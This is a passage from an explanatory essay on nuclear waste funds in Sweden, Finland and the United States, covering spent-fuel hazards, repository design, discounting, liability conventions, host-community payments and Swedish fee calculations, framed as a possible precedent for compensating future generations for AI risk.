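# Nuclear waste funds as a precedent for compensating future generations for long-lived risk

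## Spent fuel, repositories and the people not yet born

Spent fuel is the used uranium that comes out of a nuclear power reactor. It is highly radioactive and stays dangerous for far longer than any company or government has lasted. Most of the world's spent fuel sits in temporary storage. Several countries plan to seal theirs in a geological repository, a facility deep in rock, with no intention of retrieving it. Finland's government licensed the first one to operate in October 2026.

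Repositories are expensive, and most of the money is spent long after customers have used the electricity. Sweden, Finland and the United States therefore make nuclear operators pay in advance. Operators pay a waste fee, usually charged per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, into a waste fund reserved for managing the waste. The record is mixed, since the American fund collected the money but the waste still has no repository.

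Some people argue that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) owe compensation to the people they expose to risk, including future generations. Nuclear waste funds look like a working model for this, because they already take money from the companies that create a long-lived hazard and set it aside for the future.

### Why spent fuel is dangerous

Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive. Inside the reactor, neutrons split atoms of uranium-235 into lighter atoms such as caesium, strontium and iodine. Other uranium atoms absorb a neutron without splitting and become heavier elements, especially plutonium and americium. A month after it leaves the reactor, a tonne of fuel is roughly three million times as radioactive as it was before it went in, according to figures in *Spent nuclear fuel* (Hedin, 1997), a guide for lay readers from SKB, the waste company owned by Sweden's reactor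 operators.

Radiation harms people by damaging or killing cells. The dose measures that harm, allowing for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of different organs. Its unit is the sievert, but the millisievert (mSv), a thousandth of a sievert, is more convenient for everyday use. *Ionising radiation* (2011), a British government list of comparisons, gives 0.014 mSv for a chest X-ray, 0.08 mSv for a transatlantic flight and 6.6 mSv for a chest CT scan. Its September 2026 update puts the average UK dose from all sources at 2.6 mSv a year. About half of that comes from radon, a natural gas that seeps out of the ground.

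A dose of about 5,000 mSv received all at once is lethal. Small doses raise the chance of cancer later in life. Hedin explains that radiation regulators normally assume that 1,000 mSv brings a probability of about 5 per cent of a fatal cancer, and that the probability falls in proportion to the dose, so that 10 mSv brings 0.05 per cent. Scientists have directly observed the effects only of doses of hundreds of millisieverts or more, and they dispute whether the risk stays proportional at lower doses. Regulators assume that it does so as not to underestimate the danger. If they are right, a small leak from a repository would slightly raise the risk of cancer for each person it reached, but almost none of them would fall ill from it.

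Spent fuel can irradiate people in two ways. Some of its radiation penetrates the body from outside. An unprotected person one metre from a tonne of fuel would receive a lethal dose in about 20 seconds if the fuel had left the reactor a year earlier, and in less than five minutes if it had been stored for 40 years. Other radiation cannot get past the outer layers of skin but does serious damage when a person swallows or inhales the material emitting it. This internal hazard matters most for people living above a sealed repository, because hundreds of metres of rock would stop the penetrating radiation but groundwater might still carry radioactive material to them.

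### How the hazard falls, and the figure of 100,000 years

Most of the new atoms in spent fuel are unstable. Each unstable atom eventually decays, which means it gives off radiation and turns into a different atom. Some go through a long series of decays before reaching a stable form. A substance's half-life is the time it takes for half of its atoms to decay, so a quarter remain after two half-lives and an eighth after three. The shorter the half-life, the more strongly a substance radiates and the sooner it disappears. Spent fuel contains substances with both short and long half-lives, so its radioactivity drops very fast at first, then more and more slowly as the weaker, long-lived substances remain.

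SKB's *The journey from radioactive to stable* gives a timetable for the decay of spent fuel. Radioactivity falls by 90 per cent in the first week after the reactor shuts down. It falls twice more, each time by 90 per cent of what remained, first during a year or so in a pool beside the reactor and then during 40 years in an interim store. The fuel is then ready for disposal, with about a thousandth of its original radioactivity left. That remainder falls by 99 per cent by year 1,000, and the next 90 per cent reduction takes until about year 30,000. Plutonium-239 accounts for much of the slow later decline, because its half-life is 24,000 years and about three quarters of it remains after 10,000 years.

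Writers on nuclear waste often say that spent fuel is no more radioactive than uranium ore after about 100,000 years, a comparison that is easy to misread. Posiva, the Finnish company that built the repository at Onkalo, makes it, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026), and so does SKB.

Hedin compares leaving uranium ore in the ground, where its radioactivity hardly changes for billions of years, with mining it and using it in a reactor. Making one tonne of fuel takes eight tonnes of natural uranium and leaves seven tonnes of depleted uranium. For the mined case, he adds together the radioactivity of the spent fuel, the depleted uranium and the residues from the mill. The total starts far above the level of the undisturbed ore and falls to about that level after some 100,000 years. The same holds when he measures how harmful the material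 would be if swallowed.

The date is approximate. *Toxicity of radioactive waste*, by Nagra, the Swiss body responsible for disposal, gives about 200,000 years for spent fuel. Hedin's calculation covers one type of fuel and one level of use in the reactor. Near the crossing point, toxicity declines so slowly that modest differences in the assumptions could move the date by tens of thousands of years, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

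Reaching the level of ore doesn't make the fuel safe, either. Uranium ore is itself a hazard, mainly because of the radium and radon that form in it as the uranium decays. The comparison is also based on total radioactivity. A tonne of old fuel would hold about as much as eight tonnes of natural uranium and its decay products, but in a much smaller space than the ore body. Pescatore (2024), in *Beyond one million years*, calculated the radiation from bare spent fuel over periods longer than a million years and concluded that people could not safely handle it or leave it unprotected, "essentially indefinitely". A follow-up paper, *Beyond a million years* (2025), puts the necessary shielding at several tens of centimetres of concrete. This is compatible with SKB's own statement that almost all the direct radiation has gone after 1,000 years, because the starting level is so high that a tiny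 fraction can still be too much, and the uranium keeps producing new radioactive atoms as it decays.

A reasonable round number for how long nuclear power adds to the natural radioactivity in the ground is 100,000 years, but that figure is a poor estimate of when someone could safely handle the spent fuel.

### The KBS-3 repository

Nobody can do much about how toxic spent fuel is at a given age, but engineers can change how likely anyone is to come into contact with it. Hedin treats risk as the product of these two factors, toxicity and accessibility, and compares disposal to locking medicines in a cabinet.

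Sweden and Finland have both chosen the KBS-3 design, which puts three barriers between the fuel and the surface. In the Swedish version, described in SKB's *Disposal method and its barriers*, the fuel goes into a canister five metres long, with a steel insert for strength and an outer copper shell five centimetres thick to resist corrosion. A full canister weighs about 25 tonnes, including about two tonnes of fuel. Machines will lower each canister into tunnels about 500 metres down and surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells as it takes up water. The swollen clay fills the gaps, cushions the canister against small movements of the rock, keeps water from flowing in and holds back anything that leaks out. The surrounding crystalline bedrock, 1.9 billion years old, keeps the chemistry stable and the fuel out of reach. The Finnish repository is slightly shallower, at 400 to 450 metres,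 according to Enerdata's *Finnish nuclear regulator approves spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

Water moves through cracks in the rock at that depth and is the main way radioactive material could reach the surface. If a canister failed, the fuel itself would slow the escape, because it is a ceramic that barely dissolves. Plutonium and americium, which account for nearly all the toxicity after the first few centuries, are also among the elements that dissolve least and move least easily through clay and rock, which is one of the better arguments for geological disposal.

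SKB, the company that wants to build the repository, predicts that the rock will keep the fuel away from people for at least 100,000 years. No experiment can run for that long. The copper shell has been the most contested part. *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel* (Strömberg, Calota and colleagues, 2023) discusses the questions about the shell's decay that arose while the Swedish regulator and government were deciding on the licence.

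Once sealed, the repository needs no guards, pumps or repairs. Tondel and Lindahl (2019), in *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories*, count this as its great advantage, because it does not depend on a highly skilled civilisation surviving. They also report the objection that people living above may have to clean up a leak into the groundwater without being able to reach the source, and that they lose the use of any metals or fuel they might have wanted to recover.

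### Three spans of time

Reactors produce electricity for only a matter of decades. Sweden's repository will take the waste of 12 reactors, only six of which still run, according to World Nuclear News' *Sweden breaks ground for used fuel repository*. Customers of the other six have already received all the power those reactors will ever supply. Since operators usually pay the waste fee per kilowatt-hour, most of the money comes in while the reactors are running.

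Filling a repository takes much longer. SKB broke ground in January 2025 and expects to start placing canisters in the 2030s, according to its *The Spent Fuel Repository*. It will keep digging new tunnels while it fills finished ones for about 40 years, until some 6,000 canisters are in place, and will then seal the site. Finland expects to take until the 2120s to bury its roughly 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). A child born there this year would be close to a hundred by then. After burial ends, responsibility for the fuel passes to the state.

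The period in which people could then be exposed is 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations at 25 years each. Writing is only about 5,000 years old. Tondel and Lindahl point out that SKB will cease to exist once it has sealed the repository, and they doubt that today's national borders will last. Future generations may not know that the repository is there. On the coast of Japan, earlier generations put up hundreds of stones to warn their descendants about tsunamis, some with instructions not to build below a certain line. These warnings had to last for centuries at most, yet later generations, with some exceptions, ignored them and built near the shore.

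These time spans separate the people who benefit from nuclear power from the people who bear the risk. The benefit went to the reactors' owners and to the households and businesses that bought the power. Operators pay the fee and can recover it through the price of electricity, so at first the people who benefit are largely the people who pay, which is the purpose of charging in advance. But if the fund turns out to be too small in 2070 and the operators cannot make up the difference, the taxpayers of 2070 will have to, and many of them will never have bought power from those reactors. Whatever risk remains after the repository is sealed falls on people who had no part in the arrangement.

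It is plausible that people in 2100 will also benefit from nuclear power, because they will inherit the wealth that cheap electricity helped to build. That is much harder to believe of people in the year 40,000, who would still be living above the plutonium. It is also unclear whether later generations could have a complaint, since a different energy policy would have led to different people being born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

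Economists value costs and benefits over the same spans of time by discounting them, which means giving them a lower present value the later they fall. The present value is the future sum divided by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the yearly discount rate and t the number of years. At a rate of 3 per cent, a cost of 1 million euros that falls in 100 years has a present value of 1,000,000 / 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 52,000 euros. If it falls in 500 years, the present value is 38 cents.

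If a waste fund invested 52,000 euros at 3 per cent above inflation, the sum would grow to pay a bill of 1 million euros a century from now, so today's customers need to put in only about a twentieth of the eventual cost. A fund manager can defend the rate by pointing to what the investments earn. The same rate reduces 1 million euros of compensation for an injury five centuries from now to 38 cents today, which is harder to defend. That figure makes sense only if someone keeps the money invested for all that time and then gives it to the right person, or if an injury matters less because it happens later.

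## Paying for protection and compensating for exposure

A waste fund that works as planned pays for a repository's copper, clay and tunnels. This lowers the chance of harm to later generations, but the fund never gives money to the people who will live above the repository. Whether the lower risk counts as compensation depends on what one thinks compensation is for.

Protection funding is money spent to prevent or reduce exposure to a hazard. Harm compensation is money paid to a person for a harm they have suffered. Risk compensation is money paid to a person for exposure to a risk, whether or not harm follows.

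### A village below a dam

Suppose a company runs a dam upstream of a village. Engineers put the chance that it bursts at 1 in 1,000 each year, and a flood would cost each household €200,000 in lost property. The company could strengthen the dam until the chance fell to 1 in 10,000, which is protection funding. This would make the villagers safer but give them no money. It could promise each household €200,000 after a flood, which is harm compensation. Or it could pay each household every year for living below the dam, which is risk compensation. To match only the expected property loss, the yearly payment would be €200 (€200,000 / 1,000) with the dam as it stands, or €20 if the company strengthened it. Most villagers would want more, since a flood could also kill them.

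If the dam never bursts, a family that moves away after ten years will have had ten years of extra safety from a stronger dam, nothing from the promise to pay after a flood, or €2,000 from yearly payments of €200.

It is less clear whether a household that has collected €200 a year can also claim €200,000 after a flood. If the yearly payment was the price of giving up that claim, it can't, and the household has in effect been insuring the company. If the payment was compensation for the worry, the lower value of the house and having the risk imposed by someone else, the household can still claim the €200,000.

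Compensation paid only if harm occurs is harm compensation, not risk compensation, even when the money is set aside in advance. If the company paid €200 a year per household to an insurer, and the insurer paid out only after a flood, the villagers would still get nothing in the years without one. Waste funds also collect their money early, so they have to be classified by what they may spend it on.

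### What the two funds may pay for

The U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Energy to spend the Nuclear Waste Fund "only for purposes of radioactive waste disposal activities". The permitted uses range from finding a repository site to monitoring it after decommissioning, and include research, administration, transport and packaging. The use that comes closest to paying people is assistance to states, local governments and Indian tribes, but this money goes to governments, and some of it is meant to offset the social and economic effects of a facility.

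According to a congressional memo reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), the fund is based on the principle that those who benefit from nuclear electricity should pay for disposal. This principle does not settle what, if anything, the people exposed to the waste should receive.

Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund (2025) lists its tasks as receiving fees, managing the assets and paying out money as the National Debt Office (Riksgälden) decides. SKB calculates the costs that operators must cover for "the radioactive residual products from nuclear power", as the full title of its *Plan 2025* (2025) puts it. The state's own expenses are added to these costs. Riksgälden's list of them includes supervising the demolition of reactors, running the fund, examining plans for a repository and monitoring repositories.

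Some Swedish fee money goes to people outside the industry. The fee can cover what municipalities spend on examining repository plans, and the environment ministry's *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (Miljödepartementet, 2022) proposed letting it once again support non-profit associations that take part in the licensing. These grants pay for scrutiny that may well make the repository safer, but a resident who took no part would have no claim to them.

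Neither country's list contains a payment to anyone for living near the waste or above it. The American fund could pay compensation for harm in one situation, an accident in the federal disposal programme, for which the accident law described below makes it liable up to a limit. So far the big payments over American spent fuel have gone to the utilities, whose waste the government failed to collect on time. According to the memo, taxpayers have paid them $12.2 billion in damages from a separate government account.

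### Liability for nuclear accidents

Nuclear law deals with compensation for harm separately, through special rules on accidents. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Revised Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) explains why governments thought ordinary liability law unsuitable. A nuclear accident can do enormous damage, some of it in neighbouring countries, and radiation may cause illnesses that appear only many years later. Victims would also struggle to prove which of several companies was legally responsible.

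In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with this by pooling the industry's money, up to a ceiling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the sums as of July 2025. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion more in total. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion per accident. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent on the owners' contributions would bring it to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more than that.

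Reactor owners keep almost all of this money until an accident happens, whereas they pay the waste fee in advance. They do pay insurers in advance for the first $500 million of cover, at an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. That premium is equivalent to the €200 a year that the dam company might pay an insurer, and none of it goes to the plant's neighbours.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was the insurers' largest test. Adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and the insurance pools reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action for economic loss. Altogether they paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

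Sweden and Finland belong to the Paris Convention of 1960. Members revised it in 2004, but the revision took effect only on 1 January 2022 (NEA 2023). NEA's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) makes the operator of a nuclear installation liable whether or not it was at fault, and generally shields everyone else, such as the firms that built the plant, from liability. Each country must set the operator's liability at €700 million or more per accident, but may set as little as €70 million for less dangerous installations. Operators must carry insurance or other financial security, and if that doesn't cover the claims, the state must make up the difference, up to at least €700 million.

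Other countries have joined the Vienna Convention, which follows similar principles. The United States belongs to a third treaty, the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, which requires the country where the installation stands to make roughly $400 million available (300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account). In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers nuclear liability as one model for compensating people harmed by AI.

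None of these sums is available for exposure alone. The Paris Convention defines nuclear damage as death, personal injury, damage to property and certain economic and environmental losses caused by radiation. It also covers the cost of preventive measures, but only after an accident or when there is a grave and imminent threat. Someone who lives beside a reactor for 40 years without an accident has no claim for having run the risk.

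### A claim in the year 3000

The revised Paris Convention gives victims 30 years from a nuclear incident to sue for death or personal injury, and 10 years to sue for other damage. A country may allow longer if it arranges cover for the later claims. It may also set a second deadline, at least three years after victims learned, or should have learned, of the damage and who was liable. The Vienna Convention adopted the same 30- and 10-year limits in its 1997 revision. In the United States, most time limits come from state law, but for the gravest accidents a federal rule protects victims who sue within three years of discovering their injury and its cause.

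The 30-year limit runs from the incident, and burying the fuel is not an incident. A woman harmed in the year 3000 would therefore not be too late to sue merely because the repository closed nine centuries earlier. If a canister failed in 2990 and the leak made her ill ten years later, she would have until 3020 to sue. But if the canister failed in 2900 and the radioactive material took a century to reach her well, her right would have lapsed in 2930, before she was born. A long delay is much more likely, because the clay and rock are there to slow the material down. The convention counts a series of occurrences with the same origin as one incident, so she might argue that a century of seepage is a single incident that is still going on, but a court would have to decide.

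She would also need someone to sue. Liability under the convention follows the fuel, so the companies that ran the reactors stop being liable once another operator takes over the fuel. In Sweden that operator is SKB, which will cease to exist after sealing the repository. The convention also may not apply to a sealed repository. Its members left that question open when they extended it to disposal sites in 1984, and NEA (2024) still identifies it as a particular issue for repositories. A working party has been studying the question since 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

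Proving the cause of an illness would be harder still. Suppose a leak gave 10,000 people 10 mSv each. On the usual assumption that this dose brings a 0.05 per cent chance of a fatal cancer, five of them would die of it. Perhaps 2,000 of the 10,000 would die of cancer anyway, and doctors could not tell which five deaths the leak had caused. A court that demanded proof in each case would award nothing, while one that accepted weak proof would mostly pay for cancers the leak had not caused. Risk compensation avoids this difficulty because all 10,000 received the dose and each could receive the same small sum. It would still work only if someone in the year 3000 had the money and knew about the leak.

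### Payments to host communities

Payments to the places that accept a repository look more like risk compensation, because they go to the people nearby and begin before any harm occurs. The American version dates from 1987 and is paid for from the Nuclear Waste Fund. Under the U.S. Code's *Content of agreements* (2021), the host of a repository receives $10 million a year until the first spent fuel arrives, $20 million when it arrives, and $20 million a year after that until the facility closes. These amounts are not adjusted for inflation. The host of a temporary storage facility would get half as much. Under the U.S. Code's *Benefits agreements*, the only state that could sign for a repository was Nevada, where Congress wanted to put it.

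Nevada opposed the repository and never signed the agreement. If it had signed, it would have had to give at least a third of the money to local governments in the affected area, and the federal government could not have restricted how anyone spent it. Divided among the state's current residents, $20 million a year comes to about $6 per person.

In return, the state had to waive its right to disapprove the site and give up certain payments meant to offset the project's effects on the area, so part of the money it received would only replace those payments. After signing, it could withdraw only if the federal government disqualified the site or concluded that the repository could not get a licence within a reasonable time. The state would also gain a say in the design and seats on a review panel. The panel had a seat to represent the interests of those paying into the fund but none specifically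 for future residents.

Sweden's programme is less like a sale. In 2009 SKB and its owners agreed with Östhammar and Oskarshamn, two candidate municipalities for the repository, to create "added value" of 1.5 to 2 billion kronor (very roughly €140 million to €180 million), aiming for the higher figure (SKB, 2009). The target is for the measures' estimated value to the municipalities, which the parties assess together, rather than a payment of that amount. Kärnavfallsrådet (2016), the council that advises the Swedish government on nuclear waste, put SKB's spending on the programme between 2009 and 2015 at about 125 million kronor.

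The parties signed the agreement before SKB had chosen the site, and agreed that both municipalities would benefit whichever one it picked. SKB's *Continuing cooperation with two municipalities* confirms that about 75 per cent of the value goes to Oskarshamn, which was not chosen, and the remaining 25 per cent to Östhammar, which will have the repository. The measures SKB lists include teaching equipment for a course in hydraulics, support for small businesses and local associations, and a transport hub. SKB also promised up to 80 million kronor to rebuild a road if it received permission to build the repository in Östhammar.

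Eurajoki, which hosts Finland's repository, receives property tax on the nuclear buildings in its area. Östhammar has taken an interest in this arrangement, and its study of what new nuclear power would mean for the municipality's finances, *Ny kärnkraft ur ett kommunalekonomiskt planeringsperspektiv*, has a chapter on Eurajoki.

None of these looks much like compensation for risk. A payment for risk should rise with the risk and go mainly to the people who bear it. The Swedish split gives most of the money to Oskarshamn, which bears less of the long-term risk, although it will have the plant that seals the fuel into canisters. Property tax depends on the value of buildings, so a safer, more expensive facility could bring in more money than a cheap, dangerous one. The American payments double when the fuel arrives, which looks like a response to risk, but they are the same whether the repository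 is built well or badly.

The American scheme is best described as payment for consent, since the state gets the money only if it gives up its right to object. Kärnavfallsrådet rejected that description of the Swedish programme. It noted the usual view that a municipality and SKB have opposing interests, so the municipality needs compensation before it will agree. But the council thought SKB's term "added-value programme" was more accurate, because the aim was a well-functioning local community. SKB's description fits most of the programme, especially the decision to reward both places before SKB had chosen between them. It doesn't fit the road money, which depended on SKB getting its permit and so gave Östhammar a financial reason to want the project approved.

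These payments are public and go into public budgets or local projects, so calling them bribes goes too far. A bribe normally rewards an official for betraying a duty, often in secret. A national regulator must also still review safety after a host agrees. The more reasonable worry is that a municipality short of money will stop asking awkward questions. Paying both candidates, as Sweden did, reduces that pressure. The pressure grows if a state is forbidden to change its mind. The issue has returned in the United States, where the Department of Energy signed memoranda between July and September 2026 with six states interested in hosting "innovation campuses", which would combine waste disposal with fuel manufacturing and other nuclear industry.

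Even a fair deal would leave out most of the people at risk. The American payments stop when the repository closes. Sweden's agreement covers the years before the permits, construction and operation, according to Östhammars kommun's *Inriktning Period 2*. Eurajoki's tax income from the site will presumably shrink as the surface buildings disappear. The payments therefore go to people who live near a working facility with staff and inspectors, and end before the 100,000 years in which the fuel lies unattended. Today's residents can accept a risk for themselves, but they cannot consent on behalf of someone born in the year 3000, who will get little or nothing from the payments.

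### Protection first, then compensation for what remains

One way to combine these payments is to require protection first and compensation only for the risk that remains. The argument for this order is that money can replace a house but not a life, so compensation is a poor substitute for preventing a death.

Letting a company choose between protection and compensation can also give it an incentive to leave people exposed. Strengthening the dam reduces each household's expected property loss from €200 to €20 a year, a saving of €180. If the work costs €250 per household per year, the company will leave the dam weak and pay the €200. The villagers could fairly complain that this sum covers damage to their property but not the risk to their lives. The case for protection is even stronger with spent fuel, because the company could choose to pay and the recipients might never receive the money.

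After the company strengthens the dam, the villagers still face a 1 in 10,000 risk each year. On this view, the company owes them something for that risk, perhaps the remaining €20.

The main objection is that good enough prevention leaves no compensation owed. People constantly impose small risks on one another. A careful driver slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes, but owes them nothing unless there is a crash. On this view, a company that has taken every reasonable precaution likewise owes the villagers nothing unless an accident happens.

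The comparison works best when people share both the risks and the benefits. Most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, or buy goods that came by road. People in the year 40,000 will get no electricity from today's reactors and cannot expose anyone alive today to risk in return. They are more like villagers living below a dam that supplies a distant city.

A better version of the objection compares the villagers' position with what it would have been without the dam. Suppose the river used to flood the village once in 500 years, and with the strengthened dam it does so once in 10,000 years. The company has made the villagers safer overall, and it is hard to see what it owes them for the remaining risk. But if the river never flooded before the dam was built, the company created all the remaining risk. It was obliged to reduce that risk by 90 per cent, and doing so does not compensate the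 villagers for the other 10 per cent. Spent fuel is closer to this second case, since for about 100,000 years it adds to the radioactivity that would have been in the ground anyway.

The remaining risk could be very small for each person. If a leak exposed someone to the equivalent of one chest X-ray a year (0.014 mSv), their added chance of a fatal cancer, under the usual assumption, would be 7 in 10 million for each year of exposure. If preventing one death is valued at €5 million, that risk is valued at €3.50 a year. Finding the right people and paying them would probably cost more than that, so spending the money on a better canister may do more for them. They would still face some risk without being compensated for it.

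## Sweden's fund: fees, guarantees and the state as last resort

Sweden made rules about nuclear waste before it had a fund to pay for managing it. Under the Stipulation Act of 1977, the owner of a new reactor could not load it with fuel without first showing how and where the spent fuel could be disposed of with complete safety. An owner that planned to reprocess the fuel, extracting the plutonium and uranium for reuse, had to produce a reprocessing contract and show the same for the remaining waste. The power companies set up a joint project called KBS, from the Swedish for nuclear fuel safety, to gather this evidence. The KBS-3 design takes its name from the project's third report, published in 1983.

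The Stipulation Act required a plan but did not require anyone to set aside money to carry it out. According to SKB's *Funding*, the power companies had been saving for disposal since the mid-1970s, at first in their own accounts. A 1981 financing law replaced this with a fee payable to the state. Plan 82 was the first in the series of cost estimates that SKB still produces. In 1984 the Nuclear Activities Act replaced the Stipulation Act. The new act makes reactor owners responsible for their waste until they have dealt with all of it, even if their licence has ended.

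The Financing Act of 2006 contains the current fee rules. *Kärnavfallsavgifter och säkerhetsbelopp* (2026), a draft proposal for the next round of fees from the National Debt Office (Riksgälden), describes the law's purpose as making those who produced the waste, rather than the state, pay for dismantling and disposal.

### How Riksgälden calculates the fee

Every three years SKB estimates the remaining cost of the waste programme. It starts with an engineering estimate, adjusts it for wages and prices that may rise faster than inflation, and adds an allowance for uncertainty. The result is the probability-weighted average of the possible costs, which is higher than the cost SKB thinks most likely. In Plan 2025 the allowance added 21 per cent, up from 15 per cent in the previous plan.

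SKB put the remaining cost from 2027 onwards at SEK 151.0 billion, assuming that each reactor runs for 50 years. The figure rose to SEK 166.7 billion after the government changed the assumption to 60 years and Riksgälden asked for corrections. Riksgälden adds the state's expenses, which make up 3.5 per cent of the total, and consults the companies, municipalities and other interested organisations. It then proposes fees to the government, which sets them.

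The law requires a balance between what each owner will have to pay for and what it has or will contribute. If C is the present value of the remaining costs, A the value of the owner's share of the fund, E the electricity it still expects to deliver and f the fee per kilowatt-hour, then

A + f × E = C, so f = (C − A) / E.

E is also discounted. Each year's kilowatt-hours are divided by (1 + r)ᵗ, as the costs are, because a fee paid in 2045 has less time to earn a return than one paid next year.

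Suppose the remaining costs have a present value of SEK 120 billion, the fund holds 83 billion and the reactors will deliver 600 billion kWh after discounting. The fee must raise 37 billion, which comes to SEK 0.062 per kWh, or 6.2 öre (an öre is a hundredth of a krona).

A lower discount rate raises the fee sharply. Suppose for simplicity that all the costs fall 20 years from now, all the electricity is generated 10 years from now, and the rate drops from 4 to 3 per cent. The present value of the costs rises by 21 per cent to about 146 billion kronor, and the discounted electricity by 10 per cent to about 661 billion kWh. If the fund is still worth 83 billion kronor, the fee becomes 9.5 öre per kWh. The fee rises by more than half when the costs rise by only a fifth, because the money already in the fund covers none of the increase.

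Early closure has a similar effect, because most of the cost is already unavoidable. SKB estimated, on its 50-year assumption, that dealing with only the waste that will exist at the end of 2026 would cost 145.8 billion, just 5.2 billion less than the full amount. If the reactors in the example closed early and delivered 400 billion kWh instead of 600 billion, the costs might fall from 120 to 118 billion, and the fee would have to rise to about 8.8 öre.

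The real figures are close to the example. Riksgälden put the present value of the four reactor owners' remaining costs at SEK 109.1 billion as of 31 March 2026 and their shares of the fund at 82.0 billion, which left 27.2 billion to raise (the figures are rounded). It expected the reactors to deliver 853.5 billion kWh, or very roughly 600 billion after discounting, which implies an average fee of around 4.5 öre per kWh.

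No owner pays that average, because each is responsible only for its own costs. All three of Forsmark's reactors still run, while Oskarshamn has one of three running and Ringhals two of four. This probably explains much of why Forsmark's fee is the lowest. It also means that people who buy power from Oskarshamn's last reactor help pay for waste from two that closed in the 2010s. Barsebäck has no running reactors, so its owner pays a fixed sum each year.

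### What the fund does with the money

The Nuclear Waste Fund held SEK 82.9 billion (very roughly €7.5 billion) at the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It earned 5.49 per cent that year, or 4.69 per cent after inflation. This total isn't quite comparable with the SEK 82.0 billion for March 2026, because smaller licence holders, such as a university and a fuel manufacturer, also pay into the fund.

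The fund keeps its money in two portfolios, one of bonds and deposits and the other of Swedish and foreign shares. Until July 2026, the bond portfolio had to cover the net payments expected over the next 20 years. The government has cut this to 10 years, with a minimum of 60 per cent of the money in bonds, and now allows corporate bonds in that portfolio. The fund can therefore stay in riskier investments for longer.

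Reactor owners pay for work on the waste, and the fund reimburses them once the Swedish National Debt Office (Riksgälden) has approved the expense. The office approved payments of about SEK 5.0 billion for 2025, up from SEK 3.3 billion paid in 2023, according to its *How is nuclear waste management to be financed?* SKB was due to receive SEK 2.3 billion of this. Most of the rest was for the companies that own the reactors, six of which are being dismantled. The municipalities of Östhammar and Oskarshamn got SEK 4.2 million between them for their part in the programme.

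Fees no longer cover these payments. With nuclear output of around 50 billion kWh a year, the 2026 fees would bring in roughly SEK 2.5 billion, half the payments Riksgälden approved for 2025. This is normal once a fund starts paying out, but investment returns now matter more than they did when the fund was mostly collecting money.

### Why fees fell while costs rose

The fees proposed for 2027–2029 are far below the 2025 fees but about the same as those for 2026. The 2024 figures below come from *Debt Office's proposed nuclear waste fees for 2024–2026* (Swedish National Debt Office, 2023). The government adopted those proposed fees for one year only.

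| Reactor owner | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Proposed for 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forsmark (öre/kWh) | 4.5 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Oskarshamn (öre/kWh) | 7.5 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Ringhals (öre/kWh) | 8.6 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Barsebäck (SEK million a year) | 264 | 370 | 349 | 296 |

Riksgälden sent out these proposals on 29 June 2026 and asked for comments by the end of August. Its final proposal was due in September, with the calculations updated to the end of June. The government then sets the fees.

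The large drop in 2026 followed the government's decision to assume that reactors run for 60 years instead of 50, which spreads the shortfall over more electricity. Riksgälden's *Konsekvensanalys av ändrat drifttidsantagande*, which examined the change beforehand, concluded that it required only an amendment to an ordinance, which the government can make without parliament's approval.

The new assumption matches the plans of the owners, who have invested to keep the reactors running until as late as 2045. But none of the six reactors Sweden has closed lasted 50 years, and the oldest still running started in 1980. If the remaining reactors also close early, their owners will have collected too little from customers in the 2020s.

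Oskarshamn has already had a mild version of this problem. Its one working reactor was offline for most of 2025, so it brought in much less in fees than expected. This shortfall and a lower forecast for the reactor's future output help explain why Oskarshamn is the only owner facing a substantial increase.

The government also raised the discount rate from 1 July 2026, by increasing the fixed addition to the risk-free rate from 0.75 to 1.3 percentage points. Riksgälden calculated that, after allowing for SKB's higher costs and its own new inflation forecast, the change cut Forsmark's fee from 4.4 to 3.1 öre, Oskarshamn's from 7.9 to 6.3 and Ringhals' from 7.3 to 5.4. Barsebäck's annual payment fell from SEK 602 million to 296 million. SKB's new cost estimate had raised all four charges, Forsmark's by 1.9 öre, and the higher discount rate offset much of that increase.

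The higher rate is defensible because the law requires it to match the fund's expected return, and a fund with more shares and corporate bonds should earn more. The rate approaches about 4.6 per cent a year for the distant future, which is 2.6 percentage points above the Swedish central bank's inflation target of 2 per cent. The fund's return in 2024 was much higher than that.

One good year is weak evidence of what the fund will earn over the next 60, though. The extra return is also a reward for taking a risk, and the lower fee gives today's owners the benefit before the fund has earned it. If returns disappoint, Riksgälden can propose higher fees three years later, but there will be less electricity left to charge them on. After the last reactor closes, the owners will have to pay without any income from selling nuclear electricity.

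SKB's record with cost estimates makes this more worrying. The whole programme should now cost SEK 257 billion, and the estimate has risen by an average of 4.2 per cent a year above inflation since 2001. Some of the increase comes from assuming that reactors will run longer and leave more fuel to bury. But Riksgälden describes the underestimates as systematic, and the expected cost is now higher than the highest cost SKB considered possible in 2008.

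SKB has since brought in an outside moderator to train its experts to judge uncertainty better, and as a result it estimated costs more candidly in Plan 2025. Riksgälden chose not to look for further causes of underestimation this time, to give SKB room to improve, and intends to resume its closer review with Plan 2028. But customers in earlier decades paid fees based on cost estimates that were too low, and today's owners and customers are making up the difference.

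### What the guarantees cover

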